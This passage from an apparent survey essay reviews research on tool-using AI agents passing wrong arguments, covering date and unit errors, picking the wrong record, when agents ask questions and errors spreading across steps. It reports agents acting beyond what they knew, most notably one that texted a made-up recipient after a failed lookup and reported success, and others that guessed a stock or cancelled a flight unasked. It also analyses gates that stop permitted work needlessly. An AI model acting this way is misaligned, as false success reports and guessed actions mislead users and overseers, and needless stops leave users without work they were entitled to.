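Neither list records where a wrong value came from. An agent that copies an old date from a search result gets the same label as one that makes the date up, although the first needs better data and the second needs to ask for the date. Neither list has a category for a call the agent should have made only after asking a question. Both lists also group a booking for the wrong Alex with every other wrong value, and count a wrong joke category the same as a wrong payee.

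### Requests from difficult users

Deleting one detail only crudely imitates how people write. In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 label 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with language models. It found difficult user behaviour in 22.6 percent of them, most often missing details. They also built a test with 234 tasks in simulated services, including healthcare, finance and travel. Each task has one version with a cooperative user and six with a difficult one, which makes 1,638 cases. To pass, an agent must make all the essential calls in a permitted order and leave the services in the right final state.

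| User's behaviour | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 44.0% | 44.9% | 41.9% |
| Changes goals | 41.5% | 37.2% | 37.6% |
| Sets contradictory conditions | 40.2% | 35.5% | 32.5% |
| Adds irrelevant information | 38.5% | 37.6% | 33.8% |
| Is impatient or hostile | 37.2% | 38.9% | 40.6% |
| Mentions options that do not exist | 35.5% | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Leaves out details | 24.8% | 28.6% | 23.5% |

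Missing details lowered GPT-5.4's success rate by 19 percentage points, while rudeness lowered it by 7. Of the 19 models, 17 did worst when users left out details. The other two, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the smaller Qwen3.5-27B, did worst when users mentioned options that do not exist. Some agents may have failed without guessing. Yang and colleagues wrote the users' messages in advance, so an agent that stopped to ask for a missing date may never have received an answer.

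They also had a language model give each failed run from four of the models a single cause. It checked the possible causes in a fixed order and stopped at the first match:

1. The agent used a forbidden tool.
2. It made no write calls although the task required one.
3. It made some of the required write calls but not all.
4. It called tools in the wrong order or used an unacceptable lookup.
5. It followed the right steps but wrote values that did not match the expected change, such as a wrong ID, date or time.

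Only the last of these counts as an "erroneous parameter assignment". If an agent guesses a patient's ID instead of looking it up, its run will usually be labelled as a wrong order of calls, the most common label. The count of erroneous parameters therefore leaves out many wrong arguments. It may also include a few unrelated failures, because under the instructions any failed run with no recorded reason also gets the erroneous parameter label.

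### Awkward tools and failing services

*Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026), a study from Amazon and three universities, tests models on tools with complications that real services often have. It uses a simulated assistant with 86 functions for jobs such as shopping, messaging and controlling household devices. The researchers compared ten models' accuracy with and without four of the complications. They kept the earlier conversation correct so that a mistake in one turn could not affect the next.

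Special formatting rules reduced average accuracy from 66.3 to 58.5 percent. For example, the order-tracking tool expects a number such as "UPS-345", which the agent must assemble from the carrier's code and the end of the order number. Functions with confusingly similar names reduced accuracy from 48.0 to 43.4 percent, and unnecessary notices in the results reduced it from 75.3 to 73.4 percent.

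Irrelevant data lowered accuracy the most. When the researchers mixed sponsored entries into search results, accuracy fell from 59.8 to 47.0 percent, a relative drop of about a fifth. The paper's headline figure of 27.3 percent is higher because it divides the difference by the lower score.

The researchers also made services fail, and had a language model score seven agents' responses from 1 to 5. The average score was 3.72 for a complete failure and 2.77 when the error message hinted at a way around the problem. In one case, a user wanted to play something on the bedroom TV, but the list of devices was unavailable. The agent tried device numbers at random when it should have reported the fault. In another, the user asked the agent to text the last person who had messaged. The lookup failed with a hint to request fewer messages, but the agent texted the first person in the contact list,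 John Hill, and reported success. The missing value should have come from a tool, and the agent made one up, as it might when a user's request is incomplete.

### Dates, times and amounts

Some plausible values are wrong only because the user and the model follow different conventions. In the restaurant example, suppose a user types "Move it to 03/04". The schema requires the year first, so the model has to write either `2027-03-04` or `2027-04-03`. An American user probably means 4 March, while a British user probably means 3 April. Both dates are in the future and fit the schema. The same problem affects 132 dates a year, namely those whose day is 12 or lower and differs from the month.

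Times without a zone cause similar trouble. A user in New York asks for a call at 9 tomorrow, and the model writes `"start": "2026-12-08T09:00:00"`. If the calendar treats times without a zone as UTC, the standard reference time, the call will appear at 4 a.m. in New York. The right value is `2026-12-08T09:00:00-05:00`. A schema can require the offset at the end but cannot check whether it is correct.

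Confusing cents with dollars can make a payment wrong by a factor of a hundred. Suppose a restaurant's tool returns `"deposit": 4500`, meaning 4,500 cents, or $45, but the payment tool takes an amount in dollars. If the model copies the number into the call as `"amount": 4500`, the user pays $4,500. A spending limit might stop this payment, but it would not stop the opposite mistake, in which the model writes 45 for a tool that expects cents and the restaurant receives 45 cents.

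Models do fairly well on simple questions about dates when they are given the dates. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), the weakest of five models answered 57 of 70 such questions correctly, although it got only 1 of 14 right when it had to recognise that a date had passed. Four of the models called a clock tool in 93.5 percent of replies when the prompt did not give the current date, and in 17.9 percent when it did. So these models usually looked up a missing value when they had an obvious tool for it.

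Models make far more errors on harder questions. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested seven small or older models on clock changes, time zones, working days and the international date line. On 500 questions written to resemble everyday requests, GPT-5-nano answered 73.2 percent exactly right, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 57.8 percent, and the open models with usable results between 10 and 28 percent. GPT-5-nano's answers had a valid format 95.6 percent of the time, so more than a fifth were well formed but wrong. Reminding models of the format did not reliably help. On a larger set of computer-generated questions, a reminder raised the share of valid answers from Phi-4, an open model, from 74.6 to 97.8 percent, but its accuracy fell from 40.8 to 35.8 percent. The questions concentrate on awkward cases, so an ordinary dinner booking should go wrong far less often, especially with a stronger model.

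Many of the mistakes models make with time zones involve facts that software can look up. For *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025), an annotator examined 200 wrong answers from Llama3-70B. The model used the wrong UTC offset for at least one place in 48.2 percent of them, mishandled daylight saving time in 25.3 percent, and miscalculated the difference between correct offsets in 22.3 percent. A time-zone tool would prevent most of these errors if the model gave it the right places.

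Such tests do not show how often a model misreads an ambiguous date such as 03/04. The grader in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts any valid reading, so a model can pass by choosing March when the user meant April. Other tests have penalised reasonable guesses. *Switchcraft* (2026) had to edit the conversations in 86 entries (17 percent) of a function-calling test, and all but one of the edits resolved an unclear date. Many answer keys contained a year, such as 2023, that could not be inferred from the conversation.

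Calendar tasks are harder for some models but not others. In Pysklo and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.3 out of 100 on file storage and 62.2 on calendars, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 76.6 on file storage and 87.5 on calendars.

Measurements of unit errors are rarer. *Beyond Perfect APIs* includes a thermostat tool that does not specify Celsius or Fahrenheit, but missing units are present throughout its tests, so it does not score them separately. *ReflectPO* (2026) gives a single example, in which a user wants a budget equivalent to 20,000 Chinese yuan. The agent called a tool to convert the amount to dollars, but gave the budget tool 20,000 instead of the converted $2,857.14, setting the limit seven times too high. The agent later noticed the mistake and corrected the budget before continuing.

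### The next call

The yuan error happened between two tools, where the result of one call should have become the argument of the next. An agent can also copy a result accurately when the result itself is wrong. If the agent had converted 20,000 yuan at the wrong rate, it could have set the wrong budget even after copying the answer exactly.

Xiong and colleagues found more than one kind of fault in over half of their failed runs. Every kind except hallucinated names tended to occur with task deviation, and redundant information had the strongest association. The researchers suggest that an unrequested filter changes what the tool returns, which then misleads the model in later steps. If the agent limits the job search to the United States, for example, any later application will be for an American job. However, the figures don't show which fault came first.

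*Beyond Perfect APIs* describes an agent that requested the wrong recipes without any call failing. A user asked for quick recipes, and the search returned sponsored entries along with the real results. The agent correctly left out the sponsored ones and listed eight recipes, with Lamb Biryani fifth and Sweet and Sour Pork seventh. When the user asked to see the fifth and seventh, the agent should have requested `recipe34` and `recipe4`, but it requested `recipe32` and `recipe8`, both sponsored. If the user then told it to buy the ingredients, it would order them for those two recipes, and the shop would accept the order.

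## The wrong Alex and the wrong meeting: correct tool, wrong record

The agent that opened two sponsored recipes had called the right tool with recipe numbers that exist, so nothing in the call looked wrong. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) isolated this kind of mistake by giving models office tasks in which picking the right tool was easy but picking the right person, meeting or document was harder. Models that had to act chose the wrong record in about a quarter of runs. A check that made them compare candidates before acting removed every such error, but it also stopped them from acting on most of the tasks that had a right answer.

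### Right tool, right record

Suresh Babu and Indukuri describe an action as a tool *t*, the records that the agent has matched to the user's words, and any other arguments. Take a request that involves one record. If *t*₀ is the correct tool, *e*₀ the record the user means and *e* the record the agent picks, then:

- tool correctness is 1 if *t* = *t*₀, and 0 otherwise;
- entity correctness is 1 if *e* = *e*₀, and 0 otherwise;
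- an entity binding failure is an action with *t* = *t*₀ but *e* ≠ *e*₀.

Rescheduling BK-4519 instead of BK-4471 in the dinner example is an entity binding failure. For "Send Alex the latest launch document", the agent must identify both the right Alex and the right document, and the whole action fails if it gets either one wrong.

Users' requests often leave out a fact that the agent needs to choose the right record. *ASPERA* (2025), a test of simulated office assistants, includes a request to book a room for "the meeting with sales". The assistant treated the user as a member of the sales team and scheduled the meeting with the wrong people.

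### A gate before the call

Suresh Babu and Indukuri put a check, which they call an action gate, between choosing a tool and running it. For each record the tool needs, the gate collects the plausible candidates and gives each a score *s* between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the user's words. If *e*₁ is the best candidate and *e*₂ the runner-up, the gate lets the call through only if

*s*(*e*₁) > τ and *s*(*e*₁) − *s*(*e*₂) > δ,

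where τ is a minimum score and δ a minimum lead. Suppose a user types "email Alex about the launch", and set τ to 0.7 and δ to 0.2 (these values and the scores below are invented).

1. The agent proposes `send_email`.
2. The gate looks up what the tool needs. A recipient is mandatory, while an email thread and an attachment are optional.
3. It finds two candidates, Alex Chen on the launch team and Alex Kumar in customer success.
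4. Chen scores 0.85 and Kumar 0.75.
5. Chen passes the minimum score but leads by only 0.10, so the gate blocks the email and the agent asks which Alex the user means.

The scores do not have to add up to one, so two people can both score highly, and a minimum score alone would have let the agent send this email. If Kumar had nothing to do with the launch and scored 0.30, Chen would lead by 0.55 and the agent would send the email without asking. If the user meant Kumar anyway, the gate would not catch the mistake.

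Suresh Babu and Indukuri implemented the gate with prompts that told the model to compare candidates and stop if it was unsure. No separate model calculated scores, so the formulas describe the idea rather than the software in the experiment.

Scoring people by name is harder than in the example. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, tested a memory system that supplies facts for unfinished messages such as "the standup with Alex is at". In 1,200 requests, the system put a fact about the wrong person into the model's context 145 times, always when the name matched more than one person. In 94 of those cases the right fact ranked first, but the model could also read a fact about a namesake further down the list. They also tried a rule that returned nothing unless the best fact scored well above the shortlist's average. The rule did not transfer beyond their controlled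 test, so a margin that works on one company's address book may need resetting for another's.

### Sixty office tasks

The experiment had 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking. Suresh Babu and Indukuri ran each task with every combination of five models (two from Amazon's Nova family, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) and six methods, for a total of 1,800 runs, or 300 per method.

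Four of the six methods required the model to act. In the first, it worked directly from the request. In the second, it saw only tools related to the request, and in the third, only tools needed for the next step. In the fourth, it received a list of candidate records. The other two methods let the model stop or ask. These were the gate and a stricter version of it that also made the model record evidence for each choice.

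No model chose a wrong tool in any run. With the four methods that required action, models acted on the wrong record in 24.0 to 26.0 percent of runs. The rate with the list of candidates was 26.0 percent, the same as with the direct method. With either version of the gate, models never acted on the wrong record.

The errors came from only some kinds of ambiguity.

| Type of ambiguity | What makes the record hard to pick | Wrong record, direct method | Wrong record, gate |
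|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only one record fits | 0% | 0% |
| Name collision | People or objects share a name | 20% | 0% |
| Document version | Several versions or similar titles exist | 0% | 0% |
| Temporal | The choice depends on a date, on recency or on which occurrence of an event | 100% | 0% |
| Account collision | A customer has several accounts or subsidiaries | 0% | 0% |
| Near duplicate | Records have almost the same description | 0% | 0% |
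| Cross-system | The same name appears in several systems | 20% | 0% |
| True ambiguity | Nothing available singles out one record | 100% | 0% |

The direct method's 100 percent error rate on the true ambiguity tasks follows from the rules of the test. In one task, the user wants to delete "the old launch plan", but there are several. The scoring counts any deletion as an error, and the direct method required the model to delete something. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models would have asked for clarification if they could.

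The published percentages imply that the direct method produced 78 wrong actions, of which 40 were on temporal tasks, 25 on truly ambiguous ones, and 13 on name collisions and cross-system references together. The headline error rate of a quarter depends heavily on the temporal and truly ambiguous tasks, which make up 13 of the 60 tasks and had a 100 percent error rate. On the other 47 tasks, the method chose the wrong record in 13 of 235 runs, or 5.5 percent.

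### What the gate left undone

The share of tasks that the models completed correctly fell from 74.0 percent with the direct method to 31.7 percent with the gate. Suresh Babu and Indukuri call this a trade between safety and completion. They also report a "safe success" rate of 40.0 percent, which counts stopping on truly ambiguous tasks as a success. Stopping was therefore the right answer in 8.3 percent of runs, the difference between the two rates for the gate. The gate stopped 68.3 percent of runs in total, so in 60.0 percent of all runs it stopped although the records pointed to one right answer.

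| Outcome, out of 300 runs | Direct method | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on the right record | 222 | 95 |
| Acted on a wrong record | 78 | 0 |
| Stopped when no single record was right | 0 | 25 |
| Stopped when one record was right | 0 | 180 |

The paper nevertheless reports an "over-clarification" rate of zero and concludes that the gate need not burden users who make clear requests. That rate is accurate, but it covers only the tasks labelled unambiguous. It leaves out cases where an agent stops because it finds two versions of a document, even though the request and the records show which one the user wants.

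Many of these stops prevented no errors. With the direct method, where the same models had to act, they made no mistakes on tasks with several document versions, several customer accounts or near-duplicate records. Judging from the counts, the gate stopped at least 75 runs of these three types.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much trouble a stop causes. In the experiment nobody answered the agent's questions, so every stop ended the task. A real user would usually answer, and the agent could then finish. If every answer led to the right action, the gate would replace 78 wrong actions with 205 questions, or about 2.6 questions for each mistake avoided. Asking that many questions seems worthwhile to avoid deleting the wrong document, but not to avoid merely opening it.

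The experiment also does not show how much the gate contributed, because none of the six methods was just the direct prompt plus permission to ask when in doubt. Such a method might have caught most of the true ambiguity with far fewer needless stops, or the models might have ignored the permission.

### Eight meetings that every model got wrong

The eight temporal tasks account for the largest group of errors. With the direct method, all five models selected a calendar event other than the labelled one on every task. Random selection between two meetings would have been right about half the time, so forty misses in forty runs mean that the models were consistently biased toward some other event. In the failures that Suresh Babu and Indukuri describe, the models usually rescheduled an internal launch sync instead of the intended launch event.

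The models may all be making the same mistake, such as choosing the event whose title most resembles the request. Or the labels may name an event that a careful colleague would not have chosen either. Giving people the same calendars and requests would be the easiest way to find out. If they picked the labelled event, the models would be wrong. If they picked the launch sync, the labels would be wrong, and if they disagreed, the tasks would belong under true ambiguity. The paper reports no such comparison, though it acknowledges that annotators might disagree about when a reference is clear enough to act on.

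Requests about time often allow two readings. In another of *ASPERA*'s examples, a user asked the assistant to "reschedule all meetings from today to next Monday". The assistant moved every meeting between now and next Monday, when it should have moved only today's. A person would probably have guessed the right reading, because few people want to clear a whole week.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), which tests clarifying questions, uses a filter that would help here. It drops a question if one meaning is so dominant that asking would be unnatural, and keeps it only if the alternatives are distinct and lead to different answers. When five models all choose the same kind of event, that event may be the dominant meaning. The gate's results are some evidence against this, since the same models never moved the wrong event once they could stop. But with the gate they stopped on most tasks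 of any difficulty, so stopping is only weak evidence that they detected the ambiguity in these eight.

Even if the temporal tasks are ambiguous and stopping on them was correct, the gate still stopped needlessly in at least 140 of its 300 runs.

### Whether agents ask when they can

Models often guess missing details even when they could ask the user. In a case from *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a user wanted to add a company to a stock watchlist but did not name it. The agent assumed Apple and added it. When the user specified Zeta Corp, the agent added that too and left Apple on the list.

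Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *AgentAbstain* with 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is complete, and the other has a single change, such as a missing detail, that makes it wrong to act. An agent gets a pair right only if it finishes the first task and refuses or asks about the second, so an agent that always acts or always asks scores zero. The table shows the share of pairs that some of the 17 models got right for the two types closest to entity binding.

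| Model | Missing detail | Ambiguous action |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.4% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 53.3% |

Across all types, the models handled 80.6 percent of the complete tasks correctly but only 59.1 percent of those where they should have held back. They were no more careful when the task involved a write call, holding back correctly on 58.5 percent of such tasks, compared with 61.8 percent of tasks that only asked for information. By contrast, *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, has scoring rules that require an agent to clear up ambiguity before a write call but not before a lookup.

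Liu and colleagues found that seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

A model may also ask less in practice than its answers to hypothetical questions would suggest. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, showed ten models a proposed action and asked whether to go ahead, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. The same models then carried out the tasks with tools and could always ask the user questions. Every model asked less often when it was acting. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked for permission in 47.5 percent of its judgments but asked the user a question in only 4.2 percent of the tasks. The cause of the drop is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways; for example, the tasks never mentioned permission. Still, the drop suggests that allowing questions might not have changed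 Suresh Babu and Indukuri's direct method very much.

Newer models do not ask many questions either. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0 percent) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8 percent) asked a question in more than 5 percent of runs on information tasks.

Explicit instructions help more. On tasks that change something, the agents in *PersonaCUABench* asked in 78 percent of runs when the user wanted to review the action first, and in 16 percent when the user told them to act. Pochampally gave three models written rules for when to ask, and they reached between 97.3 and 100 percent accuracy, averaged over cases that called for acting and cases that called for asking. A user who worries about the wrong Alex can therefore do a lot to prevent the mistake by adding "check with me before you send it".

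A rule like "ask if there are two people called Alex" is less certain to work, because the agent has to look for a second Alex before it can apply the rule. One task in *Gaia2* (2026) tells the agent to schedule yoga at six every evening for six days and to ask about any conflicts. According to *Gaia2*, models often act on the first interpretation that seems valid instead of recognising that they need to ask.

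### Questions that miss

Asking more often does not help if agents ask the wrong questions. Of 609 questions that agents asked in *PersonaCUABench*, 24 percent concerned something the user had left out, 53 percent concerned something the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to the task's requirements.

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on finding the item a shopper had in mind. Before training, the model asked a question in 51.9 percent of cases that needed none and failed to ask in 73.9 percent of ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers, such as to add an item to the cart. Its accuracy was 78.2 percent, compared with 79.2 percent when it never asked. After training on examples of when to ask, it asked in every ambiguous case and in no clear one. The task was easier than a real agent's would be, because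 the test supplied the list of candidates and a clear case had only one item on the list.

A score for asking therefore has to count both missed and wasted questions. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, do this for programming and database tasks with missing or contradictory information. If *R* is the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve and *P* the share of its questions that address a gap, the score is

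2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

An agent that resolves 80 percent of the gaps with 50 questions, of which 8 percent are relevant, scores 14.5 percent. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 asked relevant questions about equally often (55.3 and 54.3 percent), but GPT resolved 14.0 percent of the gaps and completed 5.3 percent of the tasks, while Claude resolved 61.2 percent and completed 39.3 percent. When given all the information at the start, both completed more than 85 percent of the tasks.

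Clarifying questions are much less useful when asked late, and asking which Alex should get an email doesn't help once the email has been sent. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from longer tasks and supplied it at different points. On one set of tasks, when the missing information was the goal, agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts 78 percent of the time if they learned it a tenth of the way through, 50 percent at three tenths and 39 percent at seven tenths. The last rate was about the same as when they never learned it. In separate office tasks where agents could ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT's first question came 43 percent of the way through and Claude's came 50 percent of the way through.

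### Setting a price

The choice between asking and acting comes down to a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the best candidate is the right one, *W* the cost of acting on a wrong one, and *q* the cost of a question. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*. If the user always gives a clear answer, asking costs *q*. The agent should therefore ask when

*p* < 1 − *q*/*W*.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping test gives one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer and 0.1 for a question. A wrong answer scores two points less than a right one, so the agent should ask unless it is at least 95 percent sure. That threshold rises to 99 percent if sending an email to the wrong person is as bad as asking a hundred questions, and falls to 50 percent if opening the wrong calendar entry is only as bad as asking two. Suresh Babu and Indukuri rank actions by risk,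 from reading up to deleting, but their gate's formulas use the same τ and δ for every action. A less strict gate for harmless actions might have avoided some of the needless stops.

In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) add a separate penalty for mistakes the agent cannot undo. They score each option by its probability of success, minus a weighted penalty for the interaction and another for the probability of an unauthorised irreversible action. To estimate these quantities, they copied a simulated assistant's situation at 1,036 points and tried each available option: asking, searching, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. A controller trained on the outcomes improved the scores of three small models.

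Users' answers are less reliable than the formula assumes. In *PersonaCUABench*, 9 percent of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task. If 9 percent of answers led to a wrong action in the shopping test, each question would lower the score by an average of 0.1 + 0.09 × 2 = 0.28 points. The agent should then ask only when it is less than 86 percent sure.

The agent can also look for the answer itself. In the email example, earlier messages about the launch might show which Alex is working on it. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this choice when several agents share one person's attention. Suppose the records have a 50 percent chance of containing the answer, and a search finds it 80 percent of the time if it is there. The first search then has a 40 percent chance of success. If it fails, the second has only a 13 percent chance, because the answer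 is now less likely to be there. After enough failed searches, the agent does better to ask.

Wang and colleagues also find that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, since it can continue that work while it waits. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. With several agents, the best order for answering questions depends on what else is in the queue. If one agent asks which Alex the user means when the answer is obvious, it may delay the answer to another agent's question about which meeting to cancel.

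The calculation covers a single action, but an agent often uses the same record in several calls. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) traces the errors through such workflows.

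## One account, five steps: how a right choice drifts and a wrong one spreads

Suppose a company has two customers with similar names, Northwind Global and Northwind Labs. Dana is the listed owner of the first account and Sam of the second. In *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri give an agent four instructions:

1. Pull up the Northwind Global account.
2. Add a note to it saying that the renewal is in progress.
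3. Move its renewal date to next quarter.
4. Email that account's owner a summary.

Only the first instruction names the account, so after that the agent has to work out what "it" and "that account" mean. If the agent opens Northwind Labs by mistake, the note and the new date go on the wrong customer's record and the summary goes to Sam. The last step would look correct on its own, because Sam owns the account the agent has been working on.

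### Drift and propagation

An agent can end up emailing Sam in two ways. It may start on Northwind Global and later switch to Northwind Labs, which is binding drift. Or it may start on Northwind Labs and stay there, which Suresh Babu and Indukuri call error propagation.

They score an action only if it changes something and uses the right tool, so the search in step 1 does not count and the Northwind workflow has three scored actions. Let *b*ₖ be the record that the agent acts on in scored action *k*, and *e*ₖ the record the user means. For the email, *e*₃ is Dana. Then:

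- drift means that *b*₁ = *e*₁ but *b*ₖ ≠ *e*ₖ for some later *k*;
- propagation means that *b*₁ ≠ *e*₁ and at least one later action is also wrong;
- recovery means that *b*₁ ≠ *e*₁ but *b*ₖ = *e*ₖ for some later *k*.

Drift starts from a right first action and propagation from a wrong one, so no workflow can count towards both. Combining the two groups can hide a safeguard's effects. If a safeguard prevented 20 wrong actions in workflows that started right and caused 20 in workflows that started wrong, the total number of wrong actions would not change.

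### Agents left to themselves

The study uses 200 synthetic workflows involving calendars, customer records, documents and support tickets. In some, several meetings share a title, and in others, someone with the same name as another person appears halfway through. The study tested eight models, from Amazon's small Nova Micro to Claude Opus 4.5, and let them ask a question at any step. In 40 of the workflows, nothing identifies the right record, so the agent should ask. Over 320 runs of these workflows, the models acted anyway 571 times.

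When the models began on the right record, they drifted to a wrong one in 18 percent of workflows. Across all 288 runs, the share of actions on a wrong record was about 8 percent for the first two actions and 28 percent for the third. Only 128 runs had a third action, and in those runs the error rate rose from 3 percent to 28 percent, so the overall figures understate the increase.

Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the prompt listed the records the agents had chosen in earlier steps and told them not to switch silently. The type of action may matter more. In the Northwind workflow, the third action is the email, for which the agent has to find a new record, the owner. If many of the 128 runs ended that way, the jump may partly reflect a harder step. But when software made the agents keep their first choice of record, the error rate stayed below 9 percent throughout, which suggests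 that their main problem was failing to stay with the account they had chosen. The sample is also small. If every model ran the same workflows, the 128 runs cover only 16 different ones.

### Planting the wrong account

On workflows with a clear answer, the models seldom started on the wrong record, so there were few natural cases of propagation to study. Suresh Babu and Indukuri therefore planted the error by adding an entry to the agent's history, before step 1, in which the agent had already identified the account as Northwind Labs. With that entry, the Northwind workflow has five steps. They ran 160 workflows on each of the eight models, or 1,280 runs for each defence.

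| Defence | Wrong actions | Needless questions | Successful workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 907 | 743 | 29.2% |
| Lock on the first choice | 2,746 | 1,040 | 0.0% |
| Same model rereads the request | 261 | 2,044 | 26.5% |
| Nova Micro rereads the request | 189 | 2,056 | 25.2% |
| Software that knows the right account | 180 | 2,400 | 18.8% |

A lock stores the first record the agent chooses and makes later steps reuse it. This keeps an agent that starts on Northwind Global from switching when it later takes "it" to mean Northwind Labs, but it also prevents an agent that starts on Northwind Labs from recovering. Without a lock, agents often recovered from the planted error, because step 1 names Northwind Global. The damage was greatest in workflows like this one, where a later step depends on an earlier record. Wrong actions in these workflows rose from 61 to 1,011, which was more than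 half of the total increase.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest relative increase in wrong actions, from 52 without the lock to 442 with it, mainly because it started from so few. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 188 to 492.

Rereading adds a second model call at each action. This call includes only the original description of the account and the list of candidate records, so the second model never sees the planted entry. If it picks a different record from the agent, the software uses the second model's choice. If it finds the description ambiguous, the agent's choice stands.

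The second model does not have to be strong. Nova Micro took 208 wrong actions without a defence, more than any other model, but only one when a second call to Nova Micro checked its choices. It probably did better as a checker because it had no misleading history to read. Even the software that had the right account left 180 wrong actions, partly because it always supplied the account, even when a step called for the account's owner.

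### How often the first choice is wrong

The lock did poorly partly because of the test's design, as Suresh Babu and Indukuri acknowledge. They set the lock to the wrong record in every run, so no workflow could succeed. In ordinary use, most workflows would start on the right record and the lock would protect them.

A rough calculation shows when a lock is worth having. Suppose each drifting workflow contains one wrong action. The lock then prevents 0.18 wrong actions per workflow that starts right. For each workflow that starts wrong, it adds (2,746 − 907) / 1,280, or about 1.44. If *w* is the share of workflows that start wrong, the lock reduces wrong actions overall when

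0.18(1 − *w*) > 1.44*w*,

or when *w* is below about 11 percent. At the 8 percent error rate of the early actions in the natural runs, a lock would help slightly. At the rate of about a quarter that Suresh Babu and Indukuri found for single actions, it would do harm.

The true threshold is probably higher, because a model recovers more easily from a planted error than from its own. An agent that chose Northwind Labs by itself would likely choose it again at the next step, with or without a lock.

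Rereading probably also looks better in this test than it would in practice. The planted entry contradicts a clear request, so anyone who reads the request again can see the mistake. When the request is hard to interpret, the second model may make the same mistake as the first. This would probably have happened on the calendar tasks that all five models missed in the single-step tests.

### Fewer wrong actions, fewer finished workflows

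Rereading by Nova Micro cut wrong actions by 79 percent, but the share of successful workflows fell from 29.2 to 25.2 percent. An agent that asks a question instead of acting avoids a wrong action but leaves the step undone, which can lower both figures.

According to the published figures, about 957 of the 1,280 runs failed when Nova Micro did the checking. The 189 wrong actions could have caused at most 189 of these failures, so at least 768 runs failed without the agent acting on a wrong record. A wrong tool or an unreadable reply may have caused some of those, but the 2,056 needless questions probably caused most.

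The corrections may have prompted many of the questions. Suppose the agent tries to add the note to Northwind Labs and the check changes the record to Northwind Global. The history now contains both accounts, and the instructions forbid a silent switch, so at step 3 the agent asks which account the user means. The check has kept the note off the wrong record, but the renewal date hasn't changed, so the workflow fails. An agent that had no check but ignored the planted entry would have finished all three actions.

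"Needless" is also a harsh word for a question asked when the history has Northwind Labs and the request has Northwind Global. Many human assistants would ask too, and Suresh Babu and Indukuri accept that asking may be rational here.

Compared with no defence, rereading added 1,313 questions and prevented 718 wrong actions, or about 1.8 extra questions per wrong action prevented. As in the single-step tests, nobody answered the questions, so the success rate with a real user should be higher than 25.2 percent.

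### Older systems that kept their answers

Before language models could call tools, booking assistants commonly kept a form with slots such as the hotel's name and the arrival day, and updated it after each message. In *Efficient Dialogue State Tracking by Selectively Overwriting Memory*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2019) built a system that chose one of four operations for every slot at each turn: carry the value over, delete it, mark it as unimportant, or write a new one. Carrying over was the right operation 96 percent of the time in their test data.

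*Binding Drift* overstates the contrast when it presents its result as a reversal of this tradition, which assumed that keeping a value was correct. Researchers had already measured how much keeping a wrong value lowers accuracy. When Kim and colleagues gave their system the correct form from the previous turn, it got every slot right in 81.0 percent of turns. With its own previous form, it did so in 53.0 percent, so the error rate was about two and a half times as high.

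Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2022) named the problem "state momentum" in *MoNET*. In their example, a user changes a hotel booking from Saturday to Sunday and the system keeps Saturday. They trained a model to correct deliberately wrong values in forms, and its accuracy on one version of the test rose from 73.8 to 76.0 percent.

A wrong value can now cause damage sooner. A form can hold the wrong day for several turns and still be corrected before anyone books the room, but the Northwind agent changes a record or sends a message at almost every step.

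### Longer chains

Other experiments confirm that early mistakes can account for most later ones. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) gave open models tasks in which the number returned by one tool determined the next call. On six-step tasks, Llama-3.1-8B made 57.2 percent of calls correctly when given a correct history of earlier calls, but 17.9 percent when it continued from its own. Larger models did much better, and Qwen3.6-27B made no errors in 298 steps.

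The usual scoring rule makes such losses look like a series of new mistakes because it requires each call to match a fixed answer. None of the 869 calls that models made after going wrong matched. Under that rule, emailing Sam counts as another error, even though the agent correctly found the owner of the account it had open. Noorain and colleagues then gave credit for continuing correctly from whatever value the model had. On that measure, an earlier mistake lowered the accuracy of the two weakest models by 15 and 32 percent. Most of these models' later failures therefore came from the first error, and the same is probably true of the 2,746 wrong actions under the lock.

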